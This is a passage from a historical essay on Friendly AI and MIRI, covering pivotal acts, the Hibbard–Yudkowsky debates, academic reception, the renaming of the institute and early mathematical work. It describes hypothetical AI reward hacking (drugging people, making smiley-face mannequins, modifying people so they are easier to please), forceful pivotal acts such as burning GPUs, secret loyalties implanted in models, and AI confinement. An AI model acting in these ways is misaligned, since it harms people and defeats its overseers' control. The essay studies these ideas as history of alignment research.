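MIRI eventually aimed for something much more like a genie. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its research communications, explained the change in an online discussion after speaking briefly to Yudkowsky. By his account, the rise of deep learning persuaded MIRI that CEV was unrealistic for a first AI. Progress was too fast for anyone to settle the details in time, and the new systems were far harder to analyse, predict and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. The first priority became the smallest action that would stop someone else's AI from destroying the world six months later. MIRI called this a *pivotal act* and left the rest of Friendliness for later.

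MIRI illustrated the technical problem with a deliberately modest task. An AI must make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, without causing anything weird or disruptive. Nobody can do this now, so the AI would probably have to invent powerful new technology. But people can define success without a theory of the good life. The builders would still have to get the AI to pursue the goal they intended, avoid drastic side effects such as covering a continent with laboratories, and stop when it had finished.

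An AI that made two strawberries and stopped would not be a ruler, but that is harder to say of an AI built for a pivotal act, which would end a period of danger by carrying out a few very difficult tasks. Someone in the same discussion objected that such an AI is "a superintelligent weapon system", because it uses physical force to impose its owners' will on others. The objector didn't want to reach a good future through a global coup with AI help, and thought people should first try hard for an agreement, with some means of discouraging brinkmanship.

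Bensinger replied that the acts he usually had in mind would not physically interfere with anyone. He would use the AI to develop fast computer emulations of human brains, and the emulated people would then build an AI to carry out CEV. They might have to stop someone from destroying the world, but perhaps not if they had a big enough lead and worked quickly. The finished AI might also persuade everyone else to step back, without deception or anything like mind control.

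This shows that a pivotal act need not begin with force, but the plan depends on several things going well. Yudkowsky's usual example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he would not really do this and meant it only as a rough guide to how much power the task would need. But a group that could do it could also coerce everyone else. Bensinger acknowledged that the same level of control over an AI could be used for bad ends.

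He also called the question largely moot, because he no longer thought researchers could align an AI well enough, or soon enough, for anyone to try this. He favoured research on improving human abilities and international bans on dangerous technology. He therefore shared the objector's view of what to do, though he asked how anyone would know that agreement had failed before it was too late to try something else.

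His colleague Nate Soares skimmed the history and said it didn't quite match his own recollections or divide up the subject as he would, but might be better than nothing. It is best read as one insider's reconstruction, and the change of direction is more certain than the reasons for it.

### A mother, a subordinate and a coup

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, revived the idea of a caring superior in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He argued that people could not keep AI submissive once it was much more intelligent than they were. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts, but admitted he didn't know how.

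Hinton's aim resembles the original aim of Friendly AI, since he and Yudkowsky both wanted a machine that would keep caring about people after it outgrew their control. But Yudkowsky had warned against counting on human instincts in a machine, because evolution built those instincts for particular purposes. The comparison to a mother and baby also leaves people with less control than it first suggests. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and it normally grows up to run its own life. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

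Microsoft took the opposite approach that November. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as subordinate, controllable and always in the service of people. He wanted systems designed for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and rejected an unbounded, highly autonomous machine. In Bostrom's terms, he wanted oracles and genies. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to contain a system designed to keep getting more intelligent, so he was describing what he intended to build.

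AI that obeys people can also be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and the refusal of those people has been an important safeguard. AI could remove that safeguard by replacing them. The report identifies three main risks: leaders could build AI workforces loyal to themselves, developers could hide secret loyalties in systems that others use, and a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI.

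Yudkowsky's argument about evolved minds supports this concern better than it supports the Sysop. If power corrupts humans in particular, giving any of them a superintelligent genie is risky. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in Grace's reading group, raised this risk in 2014. He feared a narcissistic leader in charge of an oracle or genie, and thought this was a reason to give the AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

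People could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions may stop responding to what people want, even if nobody puts a superintelligence in charge. A well-behaved Sysop would prevent murder in such a world, but its rules against harm would not restore people's influence.

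Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has traditionally required, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if the request comes from Anthropic. Because the constitution also gives priority to human oversight, the model may not take control itself to stop a tyrant it has refused to serve. This protection depends on the training working, and anyone who controls the training could leave the refusal out. For that reason, Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most powerful ones.

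## How academics, textbooks and the press received it, 2001–2014

In April 2001, *Wired* magazine asked AI researchers about Friendly AI. They thought nobody was close to building a superintelligence, so they did not worry that a benevolent one might hold too much power. Academic interest grew slowly over the next thirteen years. The most persistent critic was Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on data visualization. He argued with Yudkowsky on mailing lists for years and eventually won a prize from the institute.

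### *Wired* and the first readers

McCullagh's (2001) *Wired* article, *Making HAL Your Pal*, came out the day after Yudkowsky released his draft. McCullagh described the draft as half precaution and half thought exercise, and reported that academics did not seem interested. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, responded, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be fairly easy by comparison.

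Like Halevy, Yudkowsky in 2001 thought that Friendliness would take only a small fraction of the work of building an AI. But he wanted people to do that work early, because he expected the AI to improve too quickly for anyone to add Friendliness afterwards.

Much of the article was about Yudkowsky himself, including his age (21), his decision to skip high school and his belief that he could save the world. McCullagh also quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky put his allegiance to the Singularity before his allegiance to humanity and wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." That statement was at odds with his plan to protect humanity, and presumably came from the earlier view that he was then giving up.

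Yudkowsky emailed McCullagh the same day to say that the article had too much about him and too little about the idea. McCullagh forwarded the email to his mailing list as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001). The article had described friendliness as built into the AI like genes, then discussed Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky thought it would have helped just to say that Friendliness is what the AI wants, not something people impose on it. He was also tired of hearing about code. The institute had none, told everyone so, and was appealing for money to write some.

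Some futurists were just as impatient. On the Extropians list, Matthew Gingell mocked Flare, the institute's planned programming language, and told Yudkowsky to accomplish something that needed no explaining. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, replied that he had no complete document on Flare yet but would happily take questions about Friendly AI because he had now written it up.

The two endorsements in the finished version of Yudkowsky's book came from people with similar interests. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky had told *Wired* that he hoped his guidelines would become the AI equivalent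 of Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology.

### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard published his own proposal, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in a magazine column that normally covered computer graphics. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He wanted to give them emotions rather than control them with anything like Asimov's laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. By emotions he meant values that reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour while the machine learns, a kind of training called *reinforcement learning*.

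In his design, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the result permanently into a more complex machine, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy. The complex machine would also learn to predict future happiness, so that it would not, for example, give a child sweets whenever the child cried.

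Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to one number. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it, much like Hinton's suggestion in 2025. He expected the public to support laws requiring this design, as it supports safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

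Hibbard and Yudkowsky both wanted a machine that cared about people, and both distrusted fixed rules, but Hibbard was much more concerned about who would own the machine. On 9 May 2003 he posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and another mailing list (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time). Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's four points within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

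| Hibbard's objection | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute ignores politics. Unless the public forces them to do otherwise, companies will build AIs that seek profit and governments will build AIs that seek power. | Anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values can give it a fair set. People who fight over the values are likely to destroy the world by accident. |
| The *Guidelines* use words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so rich organisations can define them to suit themselves. | The theory is "confessedly incomplete", and no guidelines could force an unwilling builder to make a Friendly AI. |
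| An AI can work out the 2001 definition of Friendliness only once it is superintelligent. Until then, its values are up to the programmers. | A young AI should not be meddling in the real world. If it has to act, it might as well do what its programmer says. |
| The theory treats intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs by the rules of probability. Intelligence also needs reinforcement learning and experience through the senses. | Reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. |

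Yudkowsky agreed that the theory lacked the precise definitions it needed, and that it would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. But he conceded nothing on politics, listing six assumptions behind Hibbard's recommendations and rejecting them all. Among them were that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate and that government workers could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe.

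Goertzel followed the argument and thought it depended mostly on takeoff speed. Hibbard quoted his comment later that month. Goertzel's view seems right, because if one AI leaves all the others behind within weeks, regulators have little time to act, but if AIs improve gradually, who owns them matters a great deal. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' desktops. He was right, since only very rich organisations can now afford to train the leading models.

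Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce and that would make a safe outcome more likely, and said nobody had ever done so. Hibbard replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI would be without regulation, and he also wrote a draft regulation at the institute's request. In the same discussion, Hibbard suggested screening teachers of young AIs the way governments screen people who control major weapons. Yudkowsky complained that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

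### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky first made his best-known objection to Hibbard on 29 May 2003, when he wrote that a machine with Hibbard's values could satisfy them by drugging people, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins, so nobody would have any warning.

Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a simple stimulus-response loop, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind has a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. A baby, he wrote, loves its mother because of simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, but these values become richer as the baby learns more about her. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him want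 to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This may well be how people come to love each other, but the argument assumes what Hibbard needed to show. He cares about both his wife and the sound of her voice. A machine rewarded only for the sound could understand her as well as he does and still choose the tape recording if the recording sounded happier.

Hibbard turned to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005). He thought it was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he doubted that humanity's wishes would converge, and pointed out that if the AI therefore decided not to create a superintelligence, somebody else could still build one by another method. He also expected the American government to take over any small group that succeeded. He cited George Davida, a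 professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government then stopped him from continuing or publicising the work.

Hibbard also argued that any intelligent machine would extrapolate, because intelligence largely consists of predicting the future to serve one's values. He thought CEV was otherwise similar to his own plan, except that he wanted the AI to keep interacting with people instead of calculating their final wishes in advance. His weakest objection was to the institute's hope of proving that an AI's goals would never change. He cited Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. But the theorem does not show that a given statement about a given program is unprovable, and computer scientists do prove things about programs.

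In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his essay on AI and global risk. It was to replace *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction, and he asked people to redirect their links to it. In the draft he quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether a superintelligence built as Hibbard proposed would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

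In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that a superintelligent system would recognise human emotions better than people do. He had also changed his design in a 2004 paper, proposing that the machine keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and that the people it already recognised confirm its judgements.

Yudkowsky replied that the book's editors had asked him to quote named people, so he had looked for a published example of the idea. He called the publication a peer-reviewed AI journal, although Hibbard's piece was a column in *Computer Graphics*. He also argued that greater intelligence would not help. Confusing a smiley face with a smile looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted, and nobody would ask the AI to correct its code, because the AI is the code. A young AI could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would get a chance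 to teach it that they don't count. Once it could make them, they would vastly outnumber people's frowns.

In the same email, he wrote that he no longer supported the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and that others could fairly quote the book as an example of what not to do. He was holding the book to the same standard as Hibbard's column.

Hibbard withdrew the idea of permanently wired recognition the next day, but kept long-term human happiness as the machine's basic value. He accused Yudkowsky of criticising a weak version of his plan, and described a stronger one. In this version, the machine would recognise people as accurately as any human could, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky kept the passage but added a footnote directing readers to Hibbard's response, *Reply to AIRisk*.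 In it, Hibbard (2006) said the example contradicted itself, since it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

This complaint is fair to the later design but not to the 2001 column. In the column, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent machine. The intelligent part could correctly identify a smiley face while the simple part kept rewarding it.

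In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his plan had a different fault, because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had described the general problem with reinforcement learning, and called the dispute about smiley faces moot. He never accepted Yudkowsky's example, but the error he admitted was closely related to it, since in both cases the machine gets its reward in a way its designers would hate.

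### The prize-winning paper

Hibbard offered a replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). He argued that only a powerful AI can learn what people value, but that such an AI is not safe until it has learned this. He therefore proposed dividing the work between two AIs.

The first AI only observes. It has a record *h* of what has happened so far and looks for the computer program *q* that best explains it, which is the one with the highest value of

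P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|)

Here, P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce the record, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit divides the score by four, so a longer program scores higher only if it makes the record much more probable. Hibbard gave the example of a program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The probability that it produces 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. He proved that this AI would report the best program accurately and do nothing else. The record is complete before the AI reports, so the AI cannot raise its score by influencing the world.

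When the second AI acts, it already has a model of the world that includes everyone in it. It shows these modelled people possible futures and asks them to score each one between 0 and 1. It consults only people who were alive at the start, as they were then, so it gains nothing by changing what people want or by creating new people who are easy to please.

Before averaging the scores, the AI adjusts them so that helping the worst-off counts for more. For instance, if it changes each score *x* to *x* − *x*²/4, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.0925 to the total, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.0575.

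Like CEV, this design uses models of people, but it relies on what they want now rather than what idealised versions of them would want. The builders therefore have to guess much less, but the design also keeps people's present prejudices. A more serious problem is that the plan for building safe AI already requires many safe AIs of human ability. Hibbard gave them the job of talking to people because the first AI is not allowed to act.

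The Singularity Institute awarded Bill Hibbard's paper its Turing Prize at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford in December 2012, although he had accused the institute of contempt for democracy. In the Space Science and Engineering Center's *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2013), he compared his research to the study of climate change and said that IBM, Google or another large organisation would build AI.

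Hibbard and Muehlhauser, the institute's director, also published a conversation, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. In response, a commenter played down the danger of an AI that serves only a small group. The commenter argued that if such an AI spent even 0.001% of its resources on everyone else, the result would be only 100,000 times worse than Friendly AI, which is negligible compared with the difference between Friendly and unFriendly AI.

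In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Hibbard warned that people would become unable to monitor AI decisions, just as they cannot check all the arithmetic that computers do. That year Hibbard also expanded his prize-winning paper in an online book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. But in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he wrote that the paper had been "largely forgotten".

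### The standard textbook

Far more students learned about Friendly AI from a textbook than from the institute's own publications. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009) summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 essay as claiming that "friendliness (a desire not to harm humans) should be designed in from the start".

This summary leaves out half of the 2001 definition, which also required an AI to benefit people, but the rest of the passage is closer to Yudkowsky's views. Russell and Norvig wrote that designers should expect flaws in their designs and expect the machine to change as it learns. They saw the task as creating checks and balances under which AI systems could evolve and remain friendly. They argued against fixed values because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the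 vote away from women. But they also warned that an AI that revised its own values might notice that people kill insects partly because insects have primitive brains, and conclude that it could kill people for the same reason.

The fourth edition (2020) introduces the problem in its opening chapter as "value alignment", which means making the objective that people give a machine match what they really want. This formulation covers benefit as well as harm.

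### Machine ethics

Philosophers and computer scientists were already working in a related field, machine ethics, the study of how machines should make moral decisions. A 2005 meeting of the main American association for AI included a symposium on it. *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, became one of the field's best-known books. Wallach and Allen compared top-down methods, in which programmers give a machine moral principles, with bottom-up methods, in which it learns from experience. They thought machines would probably need both. For example, a hospital robot might follow a rule about patient consent but learn from nurses how to tell when a patient is confused.

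Wallach and Allen discussed Friendly AI in connection with self-improving machines. But they were mostly interested in limited machines that people could supervise, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a method that would still work when supervision failed. The two subjects also used different techniques. In his prize-winning paper, Hibbard noted that the mathematical work at the 2005 symposium dealt almost entirely with AI that reasons by logic rather than AI that learns.

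Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought machine ethics was the wrong approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he argued that because people disagree about ethics, a machine that made its own moral decisions would inevitably violate some people's morals. He wanted engineers to build machines that are safe and obey the law, and he challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove their own safety even while improving themselves. That goal was very close to the institute's technical aim. His approach still depends on ethics, because engineers cannot prove that a machine is safe until someone has decided which outcomes count as harm.

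In July 2013, Muehlhauser recommended that the field adopt what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, in which you imagine how a system could fail instead of how it will work. He suggested that even an AI that only made accurate predictions and communicated through text might cause unintended harm.

### Computer scientists and philosophers consider the Singularity

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, ran the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

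In its report that August, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control of AI, and suggested that researchers explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. But it also wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected results. These leading researchers thus rejected the institute's forecast but supported some of the work it recommended.

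The philosopher David Chalmers took the forecast more seriously. He was already famous for his work on consciousness, and an invitation to speak at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2009 spurred him to write *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His main argument has three premises:

- People will build AI of human-level intelligence before long.
- If they do, AI that is more intelligent than humans will follow soon afterwards.
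- If that happens, AI will soon become far more intelligent than humans.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries, and he allowed that a war, a disaster or a deliberate decision could prevent any of these steps. He then asked how people could make the outcome good. People will have to give an AI good values if intelligence and values are independent, as David Hume's philosophy suggests. But if reason leads to morality, as Immanuel Kant held, a very intelligent machine might become moral without help, although its morality might not favour humans.

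Chalmers also considered testing an AI inside a simulated world from which no information could escape. He realised that a perfect seal would be pointless, since nobody could then observe the AI.

He remarked that most of the discussion so far had taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and the institute's own workshops, and thought the subject's speculative flavour might have put academics off. His paper did much to change this. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses in 2012, followed by his reply. One, by Yampolskiy, proposed a more secure way to confine an AI. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that minds would become much more powerful, but saw little new in the resulting conflicts, which he compared to those between generations. The comparison is less reassuring when applied to AI, since children inherit much of their nature from their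 parents and an AI need not.

### How much attention it received

The institute's publication record explains part of the neglect. In its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), MIRI reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, although it counted some that publishers had delayed until 2013. The institute was twelve years old by then, so for most of its history it had published little where academics normally look. Producing more peer-reviewed research had been its top priority for 2011 and 2012. MIRI also credited Chalmers's two papers with introducing the topic to mainstream philosophers.

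Hibbard's prize-winning paper gives some idea of how small the field was. He listed nine publications from 2001 to 2012 as recent work on the ethical design of AI, two of them his own, and commented that much of this work was closely reasoned but not mathematical. He cited Yudkowsky's essay on CEV as a page on the SL4 wiki. He also cited a 2011 paper by Mark Waser on "Rational Universal Benevolence", which Waser described in the title as simpler, safer and wiser than "Friendly AI".

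Academics mostly neglected Friendly AI until about 2009. Those who considered it more often rejected the institute's forecast or methods than its aim. Karnofsky, Goertzel, Loosemore, Hibbard and Yampolskiy all wanted AI that would be good for people. They took up the problem but not Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which he had himself abandoned.

The term also had some support outside computer science. In 2010 the law professor John McGinnis proposed that governments speed up research on friendly AI, with panels of scientists choosing which projects to fund, as at the National Institutes of Health. He preferred this to regulation because he thought bureaucrats could not solve technical problems by decree. Yudkowsky had argued much the same about regulation, but the institute generally hoped to keep governments out of the subject.

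By 2014 the press was paying much more attention to superintelligence, though not all of it was favourable. James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, wanted companies and governments to cooperate on AI security through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *The Guardian*, the roboticist Alan Winfield compared the difficulty of human-level AI to that of travelling faster than light. He wanted people to be cautious and prepared, but wrote that "we don't need to be obsessing" about superintelligence. His comparison has aged badly, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2014, while spacecraft still travel far below the speed of light.

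### Whether anyone could guarantee friendliness

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, who edited the technology journal *The New Atlantis*, put "Friendly" in scare quotes in the title of their 2011 essay *The Problem with "Friendly" Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that nobody could ever guarantee friendly behaviour, because better software and faster computers do not make ethical problems less complex. In their view, theories of Friendly AI work only if people can predict a great many possible outcomes and have "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes".

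Certainty is too much to ask, since a doctor can weigh a drug's likely benefits against its risks without knowing how the patient will react. The lack of consensus is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky had tried to deal with it in 2004 by having the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and otherwise keep their options open. But waiting also favours one side. If people disagree about whether to free a group of prisoners, an AI that does nothing leaves them in prison.

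In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom made the case for Friendly AI to general readers in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, published in the philosophy journal *Think*. They argued that humans will not always be the most intelligent beings on Earth, and that once machines surpass them, the future will depend on the machines' goals. Since people find it hard to say exactly what they value, the two suggested having a machine work out the values people would hold under better conditions.

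The philosophers Robert Boyles and Jeremiah Joaquin answered in *AI & Society* in 2019 with *Why Friendly AIs Won't Be That Friendly*. They objected that programmers would have to describe what people would value under an infinite number of imaginary conditions, such as knowing more history or never having been lied to. Programmers might avoid this with a general method, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every possible sum. But they would still have to choose the method, and different methods might lead to different values.

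Boyles and Joaquin also doubted that anyone could say what the ideal values are. Muehlhauser and Bostrom could reply that the machine is supposed to find out, but its builders would then have trouble recognising a wrong answer. Finally, Boyles and Joaquin saw no clear connection between the imagined conditions and better values. A con man who learns more psychology, for example, may just get better at deceiving people. To rule this out, the builders would have to make the imagined people kinder as well as better informed, so they would need to know what kindness requires before the machine could tell them.

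## The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

When Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued for Friendly AI in 2014, the Singularity Institute had been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a year, but it still used the term "Friendly AI" for its subject. The subject's name changed almost two years after the organisation's, and the organisation's change had very little to do with the word "Friendly".

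### The trouble with "Singularity"

By June 2012 the institute was asking LessWrong readers for alternative names. The post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's research summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", skipped the summary and sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil.

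Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularized the word "singularity" as a name for the accelerating progress of technology in general. The institute used it to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, and this could happen whether or not other technology was speeding up. A British friend of the institute avoided the word because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

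The post offered four alternatives, including the Center for AI Safety and A.I. Impacts Research. Several readers preferred the Center for AI Safety, and other organisations later took versions of both names. Someone proposed the Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research, or CFAIR, but other readers thought outsiders would misunderstand "Friendly". One expected them to imagine androids built to be people's friends.

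The institute told its readers that it would "almost certainly" not change its name within a year, but it adopted a new one about seven months later, after selling the old name.

### The sale

The buyer was Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught students and executives about fast-moving technologies. Kurzweil had co-founded it and was its chancellor. By MIRI's account, the university first approached the institute in late 2011, so talks may already have begun when the institute asked for names. The university wanted the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute had started in 2006. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and was beginning to make a profit.

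On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would carry on under a name it had not yet chosen. Muehlhauser said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations.

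The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The institute was giving up the word "Singularity" but still used "Friendly AI" for the work this money would support. A fundraising appeal from the day of the sale, now online as MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), adds that the institute would try to recruit enough first-rate mathematicians to launch the team.

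### Choosing the new name

On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said it changed its name because of its agreement with Singularity University, and chose the new one partly because of market research. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. MIRI pointed to the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory, whose names indicate little about their researchers' beliefs.

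MIRI did not publish its market research or say how many people it had asked, so outsiders cannot judge how common this unease was. The researchers' advice would also count against a name containing "Friendly", since that word commits an organisation to one approach. But the announcement never mentions Friendly AI. It describes the mission as unchanged: "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

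MIRI then put the new name into some of its old web pages, which can mislead anyone trying to date the change. A post from August 2011 is now titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, although the plan itself uses "Singularity Institute" throughout. In the December 2012 appeal, the request for donations now uses the new name, but a later passage still says the institute will soon change its name.

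The edited appeal kept all five uses of "Friendly AI", but MIRI did rename one event. In November 2012 the institute had held what its newsletter called a "Friendly AI math workshop". The following spring, MIRI's *March Newsletter* called it the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, a more conventional academic title.

### From conferences to mathematics

Muehlhauser told supporters in December 2012 that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, and that it could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Movement-building is a fair description of the years of Summits and LessWrong, but a less accurate one of the early years, when the founders were trying to write an AI and had begun a programming language for it.

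The institute had wanted to change course before it had the money from selling the Summit. Its 2011 plan put open problems in Friendly AI theory first among its strategies and proposed handing its training in rational thinking to another organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. The same year, the institute hired Alex Altair to make the study of Friendly AI more mathematically rigorous, according to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Selling the Summit left research as the institute's only activity.

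*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013), published that April, explained what kind of research the institute would do. The staff had spent dozens of hours on the question and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. They decided to put much less effort into public outreach, partly because they were unsure that more of it would help. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were also beginning to speak publicly about the dangers of AI, and MIRI could not match their prestige. Michael Anissimov, the media director, had left in January.

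MIRI also cut back on explaining existing ideas and on *strategic research*, meaning work on how AI will develop and what people can do about it. It thought good strategic research was valuable, but very few people could do it, and other academics often rejected its assumptions. A clearly stated mathematical problem doesn't depend on those assumptions, so a mathematician can enjoy working on it without believing that AI threatens anyone. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI's posting it on its blog.

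Muehlhauser gave a more personal account in October 2013, at a meeting that Open Philanthropy recorded. He thought someone had to start making technical progress and that nobody else would. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing Friendly AI research. Unlike the founders in 2001, he doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted more of the theory to be available when general AI was close.

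Giving up the conference reduced the institute's spending. According to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a web copy of its tax filings, spending fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to $0.70 million in 2013. It rose to $0.95 million in 2014 and $1.65 million in 2015, by which time MIRI had 13 employees. That year MIRI hired four full-time research fellows, ran six summer workshops and published 14 technical papers.

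### What the mathematicians worked on

MIRI divided Friendly AI theory into "philosophy problems", which nobody yet knew how to state clearly, and "math problems", which people could already write down. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values, which was central to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. MIRI hoped that each philosophy problem would eventually become a math problem, as the idea of information did when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. For 2013, it chose to work on the math problems.

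Its main example of a mathematical problem was the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an AI replaces itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version will act well, and the new version acts only on what it can prove. The old AI then has to accept that whatever its successor proves is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove outright. The AI therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with a weaker system of proof, but a long series of such replacements would leave a machine able to prove very little.

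The November 2012 workshop took up a related difficulty. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week on the problem in Berkeley. They replaced true and false with probabilities, and let the system know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. Where P is the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ, their rule was:

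If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then the system is certain that *a* < P(φ) < *b*.

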